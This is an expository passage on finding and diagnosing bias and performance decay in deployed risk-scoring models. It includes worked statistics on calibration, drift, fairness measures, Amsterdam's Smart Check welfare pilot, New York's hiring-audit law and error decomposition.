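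Within one round of training, the distinction still works, because an engineer can hold the examples fixed and change the reward, or the other way round. It breaks down over several rounds, when the result of one choice becomes the data for the next. User ratings also blur it. A thumbs up may accurately record what someone liked, but the developer decides how much weight it gets in training. A system prompt is even harder to classify, because it reaches the model as text, like data, but serves as a rule.

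To trace an error through several generations of models, a developer needs to know which model wrote each training example and which rewards and instructions shaped that model's answers.

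## Finding divergence in systems already in use

A developer with good records can trace an error to its source, but someone has to notice the error first. Many operators bought their software and know little about how the developer built it. They can still observe what it does and what happens afterwards.

Suppose a welfare office uses a model to choose which applications its investigators should check. Each month the model flags 1,000 applications, and the investigators find mistakes in 600 of them, so 40 per cent of the flags are wrong. If the figure is 70 per cent for self-employed applicants, the model probably handles irregular incomes badly. The office could not learn this from the overall figure.

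The office can also check calibration, which means whether scores match outcome rates. About 30 per cent of applications with a score of 0.3 should contain mistakes. If only 15 per cent of the self-employed applicants with that score made a mistake, that score is 0.15 too high for them. Good calibration isn't enough, though, because a model that gave every application the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

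Both checks need outcomes. A drift statistic needs only the scores, so the office can calculate it the same day. A common one, the population stability index, sorts scores into bands and compares each band's share of cases now with its share at launch:

index = Σ (nowᵢ − thenᵢ) × ln(nowᵢ ÷ thenᵢ)

If the low, middle and high score bands held 70, 20 and 10 per cent of applications at launch and now hold 60, 25 and 15 per cent, the population stability index is 0.047. Analysts often ignore values below 0.1, so they could miss that the share of high scores has risen by half. Changes in small groups are even harder to detect. If the only change since launch is that 2 per cent of applicants, all of them self-employed, have moved from the low band to the high band, the index is only 0.004.

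Staff overrides can also point to divergence. If caseworkers reject 5 per cent of the flags on employed people and 25 per cent of those on self-employed people, either the model or the caseworkers may be treating one group wrongly, and someone has to read the files to find out which. A low override rate is weak evidence that the system is working as intended, because staff who trust the software too much also seldom override it.

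### When outcomes arrive late or never

A lender may wait years to learn whether a loan goes bad. In the meantime it can watch for missed payments in the first three months, but these are only a proxy for default. Seasonal workers, for example, may miss a payment in winter and catch up in spring. The lender can check its older loans to see whether early missed payments predicted default equally well for each kind of borrower.

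Some outcomes never arrive. The welfare office investigates only the applications that the model flags, so it doesn't know how many mistakes the model missed. This is the selective labels problem again, and a random sample again helps. Suppose the office checks 400 of the 9,000 unflagged applications and finds mistakes in 12, or 3 per cent. It can then estimate that the model missed 270 mistakes, and that

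share of mistakes caught = 600 ÷ (600 + 270) = 69%

false positive rate = 400 ÷ (400 + 8,730) = 4.4%

Allowing for chance, the share caught could be from about 56 to 79 per cent. Officials also examine 388 people who did nothing wrong, so the check should be as light as possible, perhaps a second look at documents the office already holds.

### How many cases it takes

For an error rate *p* measured on *n* cases, the 95 per cent interval is roughly

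*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

An error rate of 6 per cent in 100 cases gives an interval of about 1 to 11 per cent, so the true rate could easily be 3 per cent. With 2,000 cases, the interval narrows to about 5 to 7 per cent.

Comparing error rates between groups takes a lot of data. If the true rates are 6 per cent in one group and 3 per cent in another, an operator needs about 750 cases from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the smaller group supplies 5 per cent of cases, the operator must wait for about 15,000 cases in total. A monthly report that shows "no significant difference" on a few hundred cases is therefore weak evidence that the system treats both groups alike.

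Checking many groups can produce false positives. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent significance level and no real differences, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The operator can check whether the same difference reappears in the next batch of cases. It could also pool several months of data, as long as nobody changed the software or the threshold during that period.

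### The COMPAS dispute

More data doesn't help when people disagree about what to measure. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the Florida risk tool, had a false positive rate nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones (Arvind Narayanan, *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, 2025). The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups.

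Both claims can be true. Here is an invented tool that is equally reliable for two groups and catches the same share of future offenders in each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high-risk | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high-risk and rearrested | 300 | 180 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that were right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of rearrested people rated high-risk | 60% | 60% |
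| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 = 17% |

Let *r* be the share of a group who are later rearrested, *v* the share of high-risk ratings that are right, and *s* the share of rearrested people whom the tool rated high-risk. Then

false positive rate = *r* ÷ (1 − *r*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* × *s*

If *v* and *s* are the same for both groups but *r* differs, the false positive rates have to differ too.

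A similar result holds for the scores themselves. Let *a* be the average score of people who are rearrested and *b* the average score of people who aren't. In a calibrated system the average score of the whole group equals *r*, so

*r* = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

which rearranges to *r* ÷ (1 − *r*) = *b* ÷ (1 − *a*). If *a* and *b* are the same in two groups, then *r* must be the same as well. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues proved results of this kind soon after the COMPAS story. Nobody could have repaired COMPAS so as to satisfy both sides completely, unless the groups had equal rearrest rates or the tool made no mistakes.

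Each measure can also mislead. Suppose police arrest another 300 people from group A for trivial offences. The tool rates all of them low-risk, and none is rearrested. Group A's false positive rate falls from 40 to 25 per cent, although the original 1,000 defendants get the same ratings as before. As for calibration, a lender that gives everyone in a poor district the district's average risk is calibrated for that district, even though it ignores the payment records that would show who is reliable.

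### Outcome tests

An outcome test compares how often decisions turn out to be justified for different groups. If investigators find mistakes in 50 per cent of the applications they check from group A and 25 per cent of those from group B, they seem to be checking group B on weaker grounds.

This inference can fail when the groups differ in risk. Suppose the office checks everyone whose risk is at least 20 per cent. In group A, 100 of the people it checks have a risk of 25 per cent and 100 have a risk of 75 per cent, so their average risk is 50 per cent. In group B, everyone it checks has a risk of 25 per cent. The office fails the test even though it applies the same standard to both groups.

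An unfair office can also pass the test. If it starts checking another 250 people from group A with a risk of only 5 per cent, its success rate for group A falls to 25 per cent. The two groups' success rates now match, although the office is holding group A to a much harsher standard.

A better test compares people just above the threshold. In the first example, those people have a risk of 25 per cent in both groups. But this test has far fewer cases to compare, and it is difficult to apply when people made the decisions and nobody recorded a score. The recorded outcomes also have to be accurate. As in the tax audits, an agency that counts an unanswered letter as a successful audit will overstate its success with people who seldom reply.

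### When nobody recorded the group

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to them. American researchers often estimate race from surnames and addresses. Suppose 40 per cent of people with a certain surname are black, and a black person is four times as likely as anyone else to live in a particular neighbourhood. For someone with that surname and address,

probability of being black = 0.4 × 4 ÷ (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1) = 73%

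This assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group, which is only roughly true.

Mistakes in these estimates usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a system flags 12 per cent of black applicants and 6 per cent of others. Among the people whom a researcher classifies as black, 80 per cent are, and among the rest, 10 per cent are. If the misclassified people are otherwise typical of their group, she measures

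0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 6% = 10.8% and 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 6% = 6.6%

so the gap appears to be 4.2 points instead of 6.

However, the misclassified people may not be typical. Surnames and addresses tend to identify black people best in mostly black neighbourhoods, which may also be poorer. Suppose the researcher classifies 1,000 people as black and 2,000 as not black, with the same error rates as before. If the system flags 14 per cent of the 800 black people she identified and 4 per cent of the 200 she missed, the true rate for black applicants is still 12 per cent. But she measures 12.4 per cent for the people she classified as black and 5.8 per cent for the rest, a gap of 6.6 points. This uncertainty is one reason the tax audit study reported a range.

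### Detection from outside

People without access to an operator's records can still run paired tests, like the hiring experiments that changed only the name. Narayanan describes how journalists tested Retorio, a product that assesses job candidates from videos. Retorio gave the same video a much higher score when the journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face. Neither is relevant to the job, so the journalists could see the problem without data on later job performance.

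With yes-or-no decisions, only the pairs that receive different answers help show whether a system has a preference. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs of applications, an employer's software accepts only the man in 30 and only the woman in 15. Men's acceptance rate is therefore 1.5 percentage points higher. If the software had no preference, each of the 45 split pairs would be equally likely to favour the man or the woman, and a division at least this uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time.

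Paired tests avoid the flaw in outcome tests because the two applicants have the same qualifications. But they measure only the effect of the cue that differs between the applicants. The care-management model in the hospital study didn't use race, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the score, and the model would have passed. A name used to signal race or sex can also suggest class or age.

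A researcher who wants to know how often a system is wrong needs a representative sample of queries with known correct answers. For a benefits chatbot, she could randomly select questions that people have asked an advice centre and have a benefits lawyer check the chatbot's replies. The sampling formula then applies as it does to the operator's own data. Her results may be out of date once the developer changes the model.

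Complaints are a cheaper way to find errors, but they reveal only some of them. A person wrongly charged a debt gets a letter, while someone who is never shown a job advertisement doesn't know to complain. Katyal (2019) recounts in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* how civil rights lawyers struggled to find people to challenge Facebook's tools for showing job advertisements only to men. One lawyer explained, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." The number of complaints also depends on who has the time and confidence to complain. If one group complains half as often as another, it may be experiencing half as many errors, or it may be experiencing just as many and reporting half as many of them.

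Court cases can force operators to reveal how a system works, as in Arkansas. But Katyal points out that companies often protect their software as a trade secret, and that courts have refused to let defendants see the source code behind evidence used to convict them. She argues for stronger protection of whistleblowers, who already know what outsiders are trying to discover but risk legal action if they break a confidentiality agreement.

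Incident databases collect such cases, mostly from news reports. They help a developer learn what has gone wrong elsewhere, but they can't show how often it happens, because nobody records how many decisions went right. A rise in reports may only mean that journalists have become more interested.

Journalists can sometimes test a system on real data without seeing individual records. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years trying to obtain the training data, model and code behind one city's welfare-fraud system. It got more access in Amsterdam, but European privacy law still prevented the city from sharing individual records. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, describes how the journalists wrote tests, city officials ran them on the real data, and the city returned only totals. This arrangement let outsiders check how the system treated real applicants,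 which they could not otherwise have done. However, the journalists had to trust the officials' figures, and the city could not reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing the system, Smart Check, in 2019. Until then, caseworkers read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records and sometimes visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, a city adviser says in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model to do the first screening, send fewer people to investigators and find a higher share of real mistakes. It also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one in 2021, when the Dutch government resigned over false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000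 parents in a system that used an algorithm to create risk profiles.

The designers took many precautions. They chose a type of model whose predictions people can follow, and gave it 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits. They left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes. The city consulted the firm Deloitte and data protection advisers, who approved. An advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop some features, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on all of them was "disproportionate".

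The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, which were a poor match for its work because it would have to score every application. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

Before putting the model into use, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few operators do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

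In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says people can only really identify discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam's trial partly contradicts this, because it revealed a bias before the model had affected any real application.

How biased the original model was depended on the measure:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
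|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not have been (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last looks worse for Dutch ones. The figures imply that, according to the labels, 47 per cent of the Dutch applications and 60 per cent of the others deserved investigation, so the measures could not all have been equal across the two groups. An outcome test based on the last row would suggest that the city flagged Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, although it used the same threshold, a score of 0.56, for everyone.

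The city chose to equalise the second row, to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly, and did so by reweighting the training data. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western ones deserved investigation. If each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25, both groups contribute 50. Weighting the remaining 40 non-Western cases at 1.25 and the remaining 60 Western ones at 0.83 makes the groups equally risky in the training data. This worked for Amsterdam. When the city tested the model again, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags.

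Other gaps grew. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong, and full-time parents and other people differed more in their false positive rates. The city had not checked for bias against parents. The proof rules out equality on all the measures at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the conflict between measures when it calls it mathematically guaranteed.

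The live pilot took place in 2023, from April to July according to the city's register entry and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

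Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not their uneven distribution. The correction may have been right for the earlier applicants and too strong for those in 2023. The investigators who decided which flags were wrong may also have judged some groups differently once their decisions had consequences.

Chance may have contributed too. Suppose half of the 1,600 applications came from women, and the system wrongly flagged 10 per cent of men and 12.2 per cent of women. The 2.2-point gap would have a confidence interval from −0.9 to 5.3, so there might be no real difference. If the figures were 20 and 24.4 per cent, the interval would run from 0.3 to 8.5 and just exclude zero. A longer pilot could have settled this, and the project's manager wanted about 12 more months, but any bias would have affected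 real applicants in the meantime.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the Smart Check pilot. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose own bias the project had revealed. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, calls this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. Stopping Smart Check was still reasonable, since it had failed at its main task as well as on fairness, but this did not help the women whom caseworkers wrongly flag.

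The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but doesn't explain why the city stopped using it. The entry still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications and as treating almost all groups more equally, though those claims predate the pilot's results.

### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), lists the main duties: employers must have a bias audit no more than a year old, publish information about it, and notify candidates. The department has enforced the law since July 2023.

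The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the software.

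For software that gives scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a larger gap at the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and men score a fifth of a standard deviation higher on average. Then 54 per cent of men and 46 per cent of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5 per cent of applicants, it picks about 6 per cent of the men and 4 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.66.

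Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits and found 116, posted by 31 organisations, some of them software vendors. Only about 2 per cent of America's 500 largest companies had an audit they could find. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. The researchers calculated how much the missing data could change the results. If another 20 applicants in the example above had not stated their sex, all 20 might be women. Women's selection rate could then be anywhere from 40 ÷ 120 = 33 per cent, if none of the 20 were selected, to 60 ÷ 120 = 50 per cent, if all of them were, and the impact ratio could be from 0.67 to 1.

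On this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the impact ratios the researchers could check might fall below 0.8, compared with 28 per cent if the missing applicants resembled the others. Some audits were even less informative. At least one used randomly generated scores for invented applicants, which would look fair even if the product were biased.

A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Wright and colleagues (2024) call this "null compliance". State auditors also called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline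 with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the right department.

The department agreed to most of the state's recommendations. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner interested in algorithmic decisions. This makes stricter enforcement more likely, but it isn't evidence that employers now comply.

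The European Union's AI Act goes further in its written requirements. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and welfare, will have to manage risks, examine their data and allow for human oversight. The 2024 text also requires them to monitor these systems after sale. But the EU amended the Act in 2026, and most of these duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The European Parliament expects the Act to take full effect in 2028, according to its timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly gave developers more time and left the Act's excessive demands in place. As of December 2026, there is therefore no compliance record to assess for the high-risk duties.

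### Do these statistics matter to people?

Narayanan doubts that we can learn much from such measurements about what happens to people. He argues that even if COMPAS had had equal error rates, people could still have questioned whether a state may jail someone for a crime they haven't committed yet. Makers of hiring software advertise their bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent researchers test whether the products predict job performance. Software that picked candidates at random would have an impact ratio of about 1.

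A model's effect also depends on the people who use it. Narayanan cites research on why introducing bail risk scores in Kentucky benefited white defendants more than black ones. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities. Suppose scores lead rural judges to release 20 more of every 100 defendants and urban judges 5 more. If half of white defendants and a tenth of black defendants are in rural counties, releases rise by 12.5 per 100 white defendants and 6.5 per 100 black defendants.

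This is a good reason to look beyond the model, but a weaker reason not to measure it. Critics had objected to Amsterdam's pilot on principle for more than a year without success, but the city's statistics gave it a reason to end the pilot after 1,600 applications. Narayanan accepts that error rates can be useful for diagnosis, but he objects to treating equal rates as the goal.

An operator can find harm that error rates miss by measuring more of the process. Suppose a welfare office uses a model that wrongly flags 10 per cent of applicants in each of two groups. If investigators clear people in one group within a week but leave those in the other without money for two months, the equal error rates hide most of the harm. To detect it, the office has to record how long each investigation takes, how much money people lose and how often they win on appeal. It could also randomly assign applications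 to the model or to caseworkers, then compare how many eligible people in each group got the right payment on time.

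## Telling data problems from algorithm problems

An operator who knows that a system makes errors on some kind of case still has to decide what to repair. The heart-attack and hiring models had the same symptom, but more records fixed only one of them. An engineer can often tell whether the data or the algorithm is at fault by changing one part of the system and holding the rest constant.

### Three parts of a group's error

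Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict how many days each patient will stay. Its average squared error is 10 for adults and 20 for children. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into three parts that need different remedies.

Let *y* be a patient's actual stay and *m* the average stay of all patients with the same recorded features. On average, no prediction based on those features alone can beat *m*. Let *f* be the prediction of a model trained on one sample of past patients, and *g* the average prediction of models trained in the same way on many such samples. Then

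*y* − *f* = (*y* − *m*) + (*m* − *g*) + (*g* − *f*)

Now square both sides and average over many patients and samples. The cross terms vanish, because the stays average out to *m*, the predictions average out to *g*, and a new patient's stay doesn't depend on which old records the hospital trained on. That leaves

average squared error = noise + model-fit error + variance

Noise is the average of (*y* − *m*)², which measures how much outcomes vary among patients who look identical in the records. Model-fit error is the average of (*m* − *g*)², which is what this type of model gets wrong even with a typical sample. Variance is the average of (*g* − *f*)², which comes from the particular sample used. Chen and colleagues call model-fit error "bias", a narrower idea than systematic divergence because it compares predictions with recorded outcomes, not with what the operator wants.

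Suppose the hospital's errors split like this:

| | Noise | Model-fit error | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Children | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Gap | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

Variance accounts for 6 of the 10 points, so the hospital should start by getting more children's records. If twice as many records halve the variance, the children's error falls to 16 and the gap to 6. To reduce model-fit error, the hospital would need a more flexible model, perhaps one in which the effect of age can differ between illnesses. To reduce noise, it would need new features, such as whether anyone at home can look after the patient.

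If no more children's records exist, the hospital can restrict the model more tightly. According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), this can lower variance but raise model-fit error, so it may not help.

Even the best possible model would have errors of 6 for adults and 8 for children. Chen and colleagues prove that closing a gap in noise requires either new information or levelling down again, by making predictions that are worse than the best possible ones.

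For yes-or-no decisions, the variance term can change sign. Suppose 60 of 100 models wrongly refuse an applicant. If they all followed the majority, the error rate would be 100 per cent, so their disagreement lowers it to 60 per cent. More data might make the models agree, which would leave the applicant worse off.

### Estimating the parts

Variance is the easiest part to estimate. A developer can train models on random resamples of the data and measure how much they disagree, as Cooper and colleagues did with COMPAS. They warn that comparing only a handful of models, as developers usually do, can give unreliable results when variance is high. The disagreement can also differ between groups. Their models disagreed more about men than about women on a set of census income data, but about equally for both racial groups on the COMPAS data. Low variance is not evidence of accuracy, because all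 the models can agree on a wrong prediction.

Noise and model-fit error are harder to separate because nobody observes *m*. Without assumptions about the data, no method's estimate of the noise is guaranteed to approach the true value at any particular rate as records accumulate. Comparing two models on the same patients can still show the difference between their model-fit errors, because the noise is the same for both. Suppose a more flexible model has an error of 18 for children, of which 9 is variance. Noise and model-fit error then add up to 9, compared with 20 − 8 = 12 for the old model, so model-fit error has fallen by 3.

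A learning curve shows how a group's error falls as its training data grow. Chen and colleagues use the formula

error for group *a* = α × *n*^(−β) + δ

where *n* is the number of training cases from the group, and α, β and δ are numbers fitted separately for each group. The floor, δ, is the noise plus any model-fit error that would remain with unlimited data. To draw the curve, the hospital trains models on parts of the data it already has:

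| Children's records used | Squared error |
|---|---|
| 250 | 44 |
| 500 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 20 |

The first doubling lowers the error by 16 and the second by 8. If each further doubling lowers it by half as much as the last, the remaining reductions are 4 + 2 + 1 + …, which add up to 8. The floor is therefore 12, and the curve is 8,000 ÷ *n* + 12. With 4,000 records, the hospital could expect an error of 14.

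Chen and colleagues found the floor of real curves hard to estimate at practical sample sizes, because the part of the error that shrinks with more data still dominates. Two groups' curves can also cross up to twice, so a gap that closes at one sample size may open again at a larger one.

### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried the method on three prediction tasks. The first used census data on 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8 per cent of the high-earning women and 38.8 per cent of the high-earning men, though the women's figure has a margin of error of 6.4 points. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between the sexes by 40 per cent. The learning curves suggested that a gap of about 4 points would remain even with unlimited data.

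Much of that difference was among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2 per cent of high-earning women and 15.7 per cent of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54.3 and 46.1 per cent. This may be because the features predict managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, dividing "manager" into finer categories might help more than adding more people to the data.

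The second task was to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients from the notes that staff wrote in the first 48 hours. White patients made up about 71 per cent of the data but did not have the lowest error rate. Hispanic and black patients had similar death rates, 10.3 and 10.9 per cent, but very different error rates. So neither group size nor death rate was enough to explain the differences in error. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12 to 30 per cent across ethnic groups, and the learning curves suggested that data from more patients would not help. Chen and colleagues recommended adding features such as laboratory results and a fuller medical history.

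In the third task, the model predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, of which only 18 per cent were of books by women. The squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. The estimated floors were almost equal, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, so noise was an unlikely cause. Adding reviews of both kinds lowered both errors, but the gap remained. The researchers then held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added only reviews of women's books. By the time the numbers were equal, the error for women's books was well below that for men's. The dataset has far more than 1,939 reviews of men's books, so the experiment withheld reviews of men's books as well as adding reviews of women's. It still suggests that the model had too few reviews of women's books.

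These comparisons depend on choosing the right groups. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) describes a way to search for them. The method sorts the test cases by a feature such as age, subtracts the overall average error from each case's error, and keeps a running total. If errors are unrelated to age, the total stays near zero. If predictions are too low for everyone under 30, the total falls until 30 and then climbs back, and the turning point shows where to divide the cases. A second running total, of squared errors, finds groups whose predictions are erratic but not consistently too high or too low. Groups found this second way don't necessarily need more data, because noise as well as variance can scatter errors widely.

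### Wrong labels spoil the test as well

Chen and colleagues assume the labels are correct and leave errors in them outside the scope of their work, which is a serious limit. The fault in the care-management model, for example, was the use of medical bills as the target. The model predicted bills about equally well for black and white patients, so the decomposition would have found almost no gap to explain.

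Wrong labels can also exaggerate a gap. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) examines software that outlines breast tumours on scans, which tends to do worse for younger patients. Each of the 1,506 cases had one outline checked or drawn by expert radiologists and one drawn automatically. The researchers trained models on equal numbers of patients from three age groups and measured how closely the outlines overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1.

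| Training outlines | Test outlines | Aged 40 or under | Aged 55 or over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Expert | Automatic | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Expert, equal shares of hard cases | Expert | 0.732 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
| Automatic | Expert | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The first two rows describe the same model. Testing it against the automatic outlines made the gap look 40 per cent larger than it was. Training on those outlines widened the real gap by 66 per cent.

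Equalising the number of patients and the share of hard cases left most of the gap in place. Parikh and colleagues conclude that younger patients' tumours, which were on average 66 per cent larger, differ in kind. But they reached this conclusion by elimination and didn't vary the total number of younger patients, so more scans of those unusual tumours might still help.

### When a working model gets worse

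If a model used to work and its error rate has risen, an operator can ask whether the cases have changed or whether the same features now mean something different. Let e₀(*x*) be the error rate for cases with features *x* before the change, and e₁(*x*) the rate afterwards. Then

rise in error = (average e₀ over new cases − average e₀ over old cases) + average of (e₁ − e₀) over new cases

The first part is the effect of a changed mix of cases. The second is the effect of a changed link between features and outcome. Suppose a lender's model behaves like this:

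| | Share of applicants before | Error rate before | Share now | Error rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 80% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 20% | 50% | 30% |

The overall error rate has risen from 8 to 17.5 per cent. The new mix would have raised it to 12.5 per cent at the old error rates, so the mix accounts for 4.5 points of the rise and the changed link for the other 5. The lender may need more self-employed borrowers in its training data to address the change in mix, and recent ones to address the changed link.

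A change in the mix of inputs doesn't always make a model perform worse. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), tissue images from two outside sites both differed greatly from the original images, but the model became much worse at recognising tumours at only one site. A drift alarm alone would not have shown which site had the drop in performance.

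*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) turns this idea into an ordered procedure for explaining why a credit model's KS statistic has fallen. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the shares of bad and good payers who score below any one cut-off. The procedure first rules out chance, then adjusts for a changed mix of loan products, then for other changes in applicants' features, and attributes any remaining decline to the model.

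In one of Wang's simulations, the share of high-risk applicants rose from 35 to 75 per cent, and KS, a measure of how well a score separates good from bad payers, fell from 51.3 to 21.5 per cent. Reweighting the old applicants to resemble the new ones gave a KS of 20.7 per cent, so the change in mix explained the fall. In another simulation, KS fell from 74.6 to 27.3 per cent, but reweighting gave 75.4 per cent, so the change in mix did not explain the fall. Even when the mix explains a fall, the lender still separates good from bad payers less well than before. Wang also knew the causes in advance because the cases were simulated.

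An average fall in performance can hide a much larger fall for some groups of people. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SHIFT for finding these groups. The user sets the smallest group and the smallest fall in performance worth investigating. SHIFT then tests whether performance has fallen by at least that much in any such group because of a change in the mix of cases or in the link between features and outcomes. If it has, SHIFT tests which features could explain the fall.

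The researchers took a model trained in Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance and applied it to people in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 per cent overall and by 19.4 per cent in a group that made up half of the Louisiana data. They then updated the model only for that group, using the demographic features that SHIFT had identified. Given one person with public insurance and one without, the updated model ranked them correctly 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 73.0 per cent after full retraining and 69.2 per cent before any update. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap. But full retraining made predictions worse for some other people, which the targeted update largely avoided.

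In their second example, a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions lost 6.1 per cent of its accuracy when the researchers moved it from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits both as a change in the mix and as a change in the link. When one feature appears in both places, its definition may have changed. The researchers found that the two hospitals used different methods to extract this number from their records. After the researchers corrected for this, the test no longer found a significant loss from a changed mix.

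### Inactive users or a failed join

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains why such faults are easy to mistake for real change. A music streaming service predicts which users will cancel, partly from how much they listen. To count each user's listening, the software matches a table of accounts to a table of listening events (a "join"). If the match fails, it records zero.

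Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users are inactive and 40 per cent of them cancel, while 5 per cent of the 800 active users do. That makes 80 + 40 = 120 cancellations. Now the data show 600 users with no activity. There are two possible explanations:

| | Users recorded as inactive | Actually inactive | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 users stopped listening | 600 | 600 | 600 × 40% + 400 × 5% = 260 |
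| The join failed for 400 active users | 600 | 200 | 200 × 40% + 800 × 5% = 120 |

The activity records are the same whether users have changed or the join has failed. A failed join only requires a software repair, but a service that assumes its users have changed may retrain the model or offer discounts to people who never meant to leave.

Methods that estimate a model's performance before the outcomes are known have to assume one explanation or the other. Importance weighting gives more weight to past users who resemble the current ones, which is right if behaviour has changed. Optimal transport pairs each current record with a past one and uses the past record's outcome, which is right if only the records have changed. Leest and colleagues tested both on real streaming data with simulated changes. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines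 the share of flagged users who leave with the share of leavers the model flags.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
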